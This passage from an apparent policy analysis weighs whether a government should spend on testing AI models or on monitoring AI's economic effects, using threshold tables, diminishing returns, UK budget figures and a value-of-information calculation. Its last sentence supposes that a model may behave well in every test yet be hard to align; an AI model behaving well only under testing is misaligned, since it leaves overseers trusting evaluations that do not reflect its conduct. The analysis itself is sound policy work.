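|---|---|
| No change | 90% |
| Testing is worth 100 if alignment is hard | 99% |
| Testing is worth only 4 if alignment is hard | 75% |
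| Monitoring is worth 5 if alignment is hard | 83% |
| Monitoring is worth 6 if alignment is easy | 69% |
| Testing is worth 3 if alignment is easy | Monitoring never leads |

Someone who finds *Gradual Disempowerment* convincing might value monitoring at 6 or more if alignment is easy. Someone who thinks obedient models will soon help terrorists make pathogens might raise the value of testing to 3 or above, and monitoring would then no longer be the stronger reason for technical staff even if alignment is easy. Which reason is stronger in that case depends mainly on how much harm malicious users will cause compared with ordinary ones, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

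#### When testing already has more money

Existing budgets can change the result more than any of these values. The first few testers find the most obvious dangers, so the hundredth probably adds less. Suppose testing already receives five times as much money as monitoring. If that halves the value of the next pound spent on testing, to 1 in the easy case and 5 in the hard one, the threshold falls from 90% to 67%. If it cuts the value to a fifth of its original level, the threshold falls to 28%, and a government that thought the two cases equally likely should spend the pound on monitoring.

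Britain spends more on testing AI models than on monitoring AI's effects on the economy. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry, and an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Spread over four years, the extra money would give the institute £30 million a year on top of its earlier £66 million. These figures exaggerate the gap, since some of the institute's money pays for research on society, and the Office for National Statistics has its own budget. Even so, another million pounds might achieve more in the smaller programme, where it could pay for a usable record of AI use by occupation, than in a large testing team, where it might make little difference.

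#### The value of finding out

The model treats p as fixed, but testing can change it. Suppose p is 0.9, so that monitoring and testing are each worth 2.8. If the government could first learn for certain whether alignment was easy, it would choose monitoring nine times in ten, for a value of 3, and testing once in ten, for a value of 10. The expected value would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7, about a third more than without the information.

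At p = 0.5 the same knowledge would raise the expected value only from 6 to 6.5, because the government would choose testing anyway. Evidence about alignment is therefore most useful to a government that is almost confident enough to move its money elsewhere. Real tests would be worth less than calculated here, because a model that behaves well in every test may still be hard to align.
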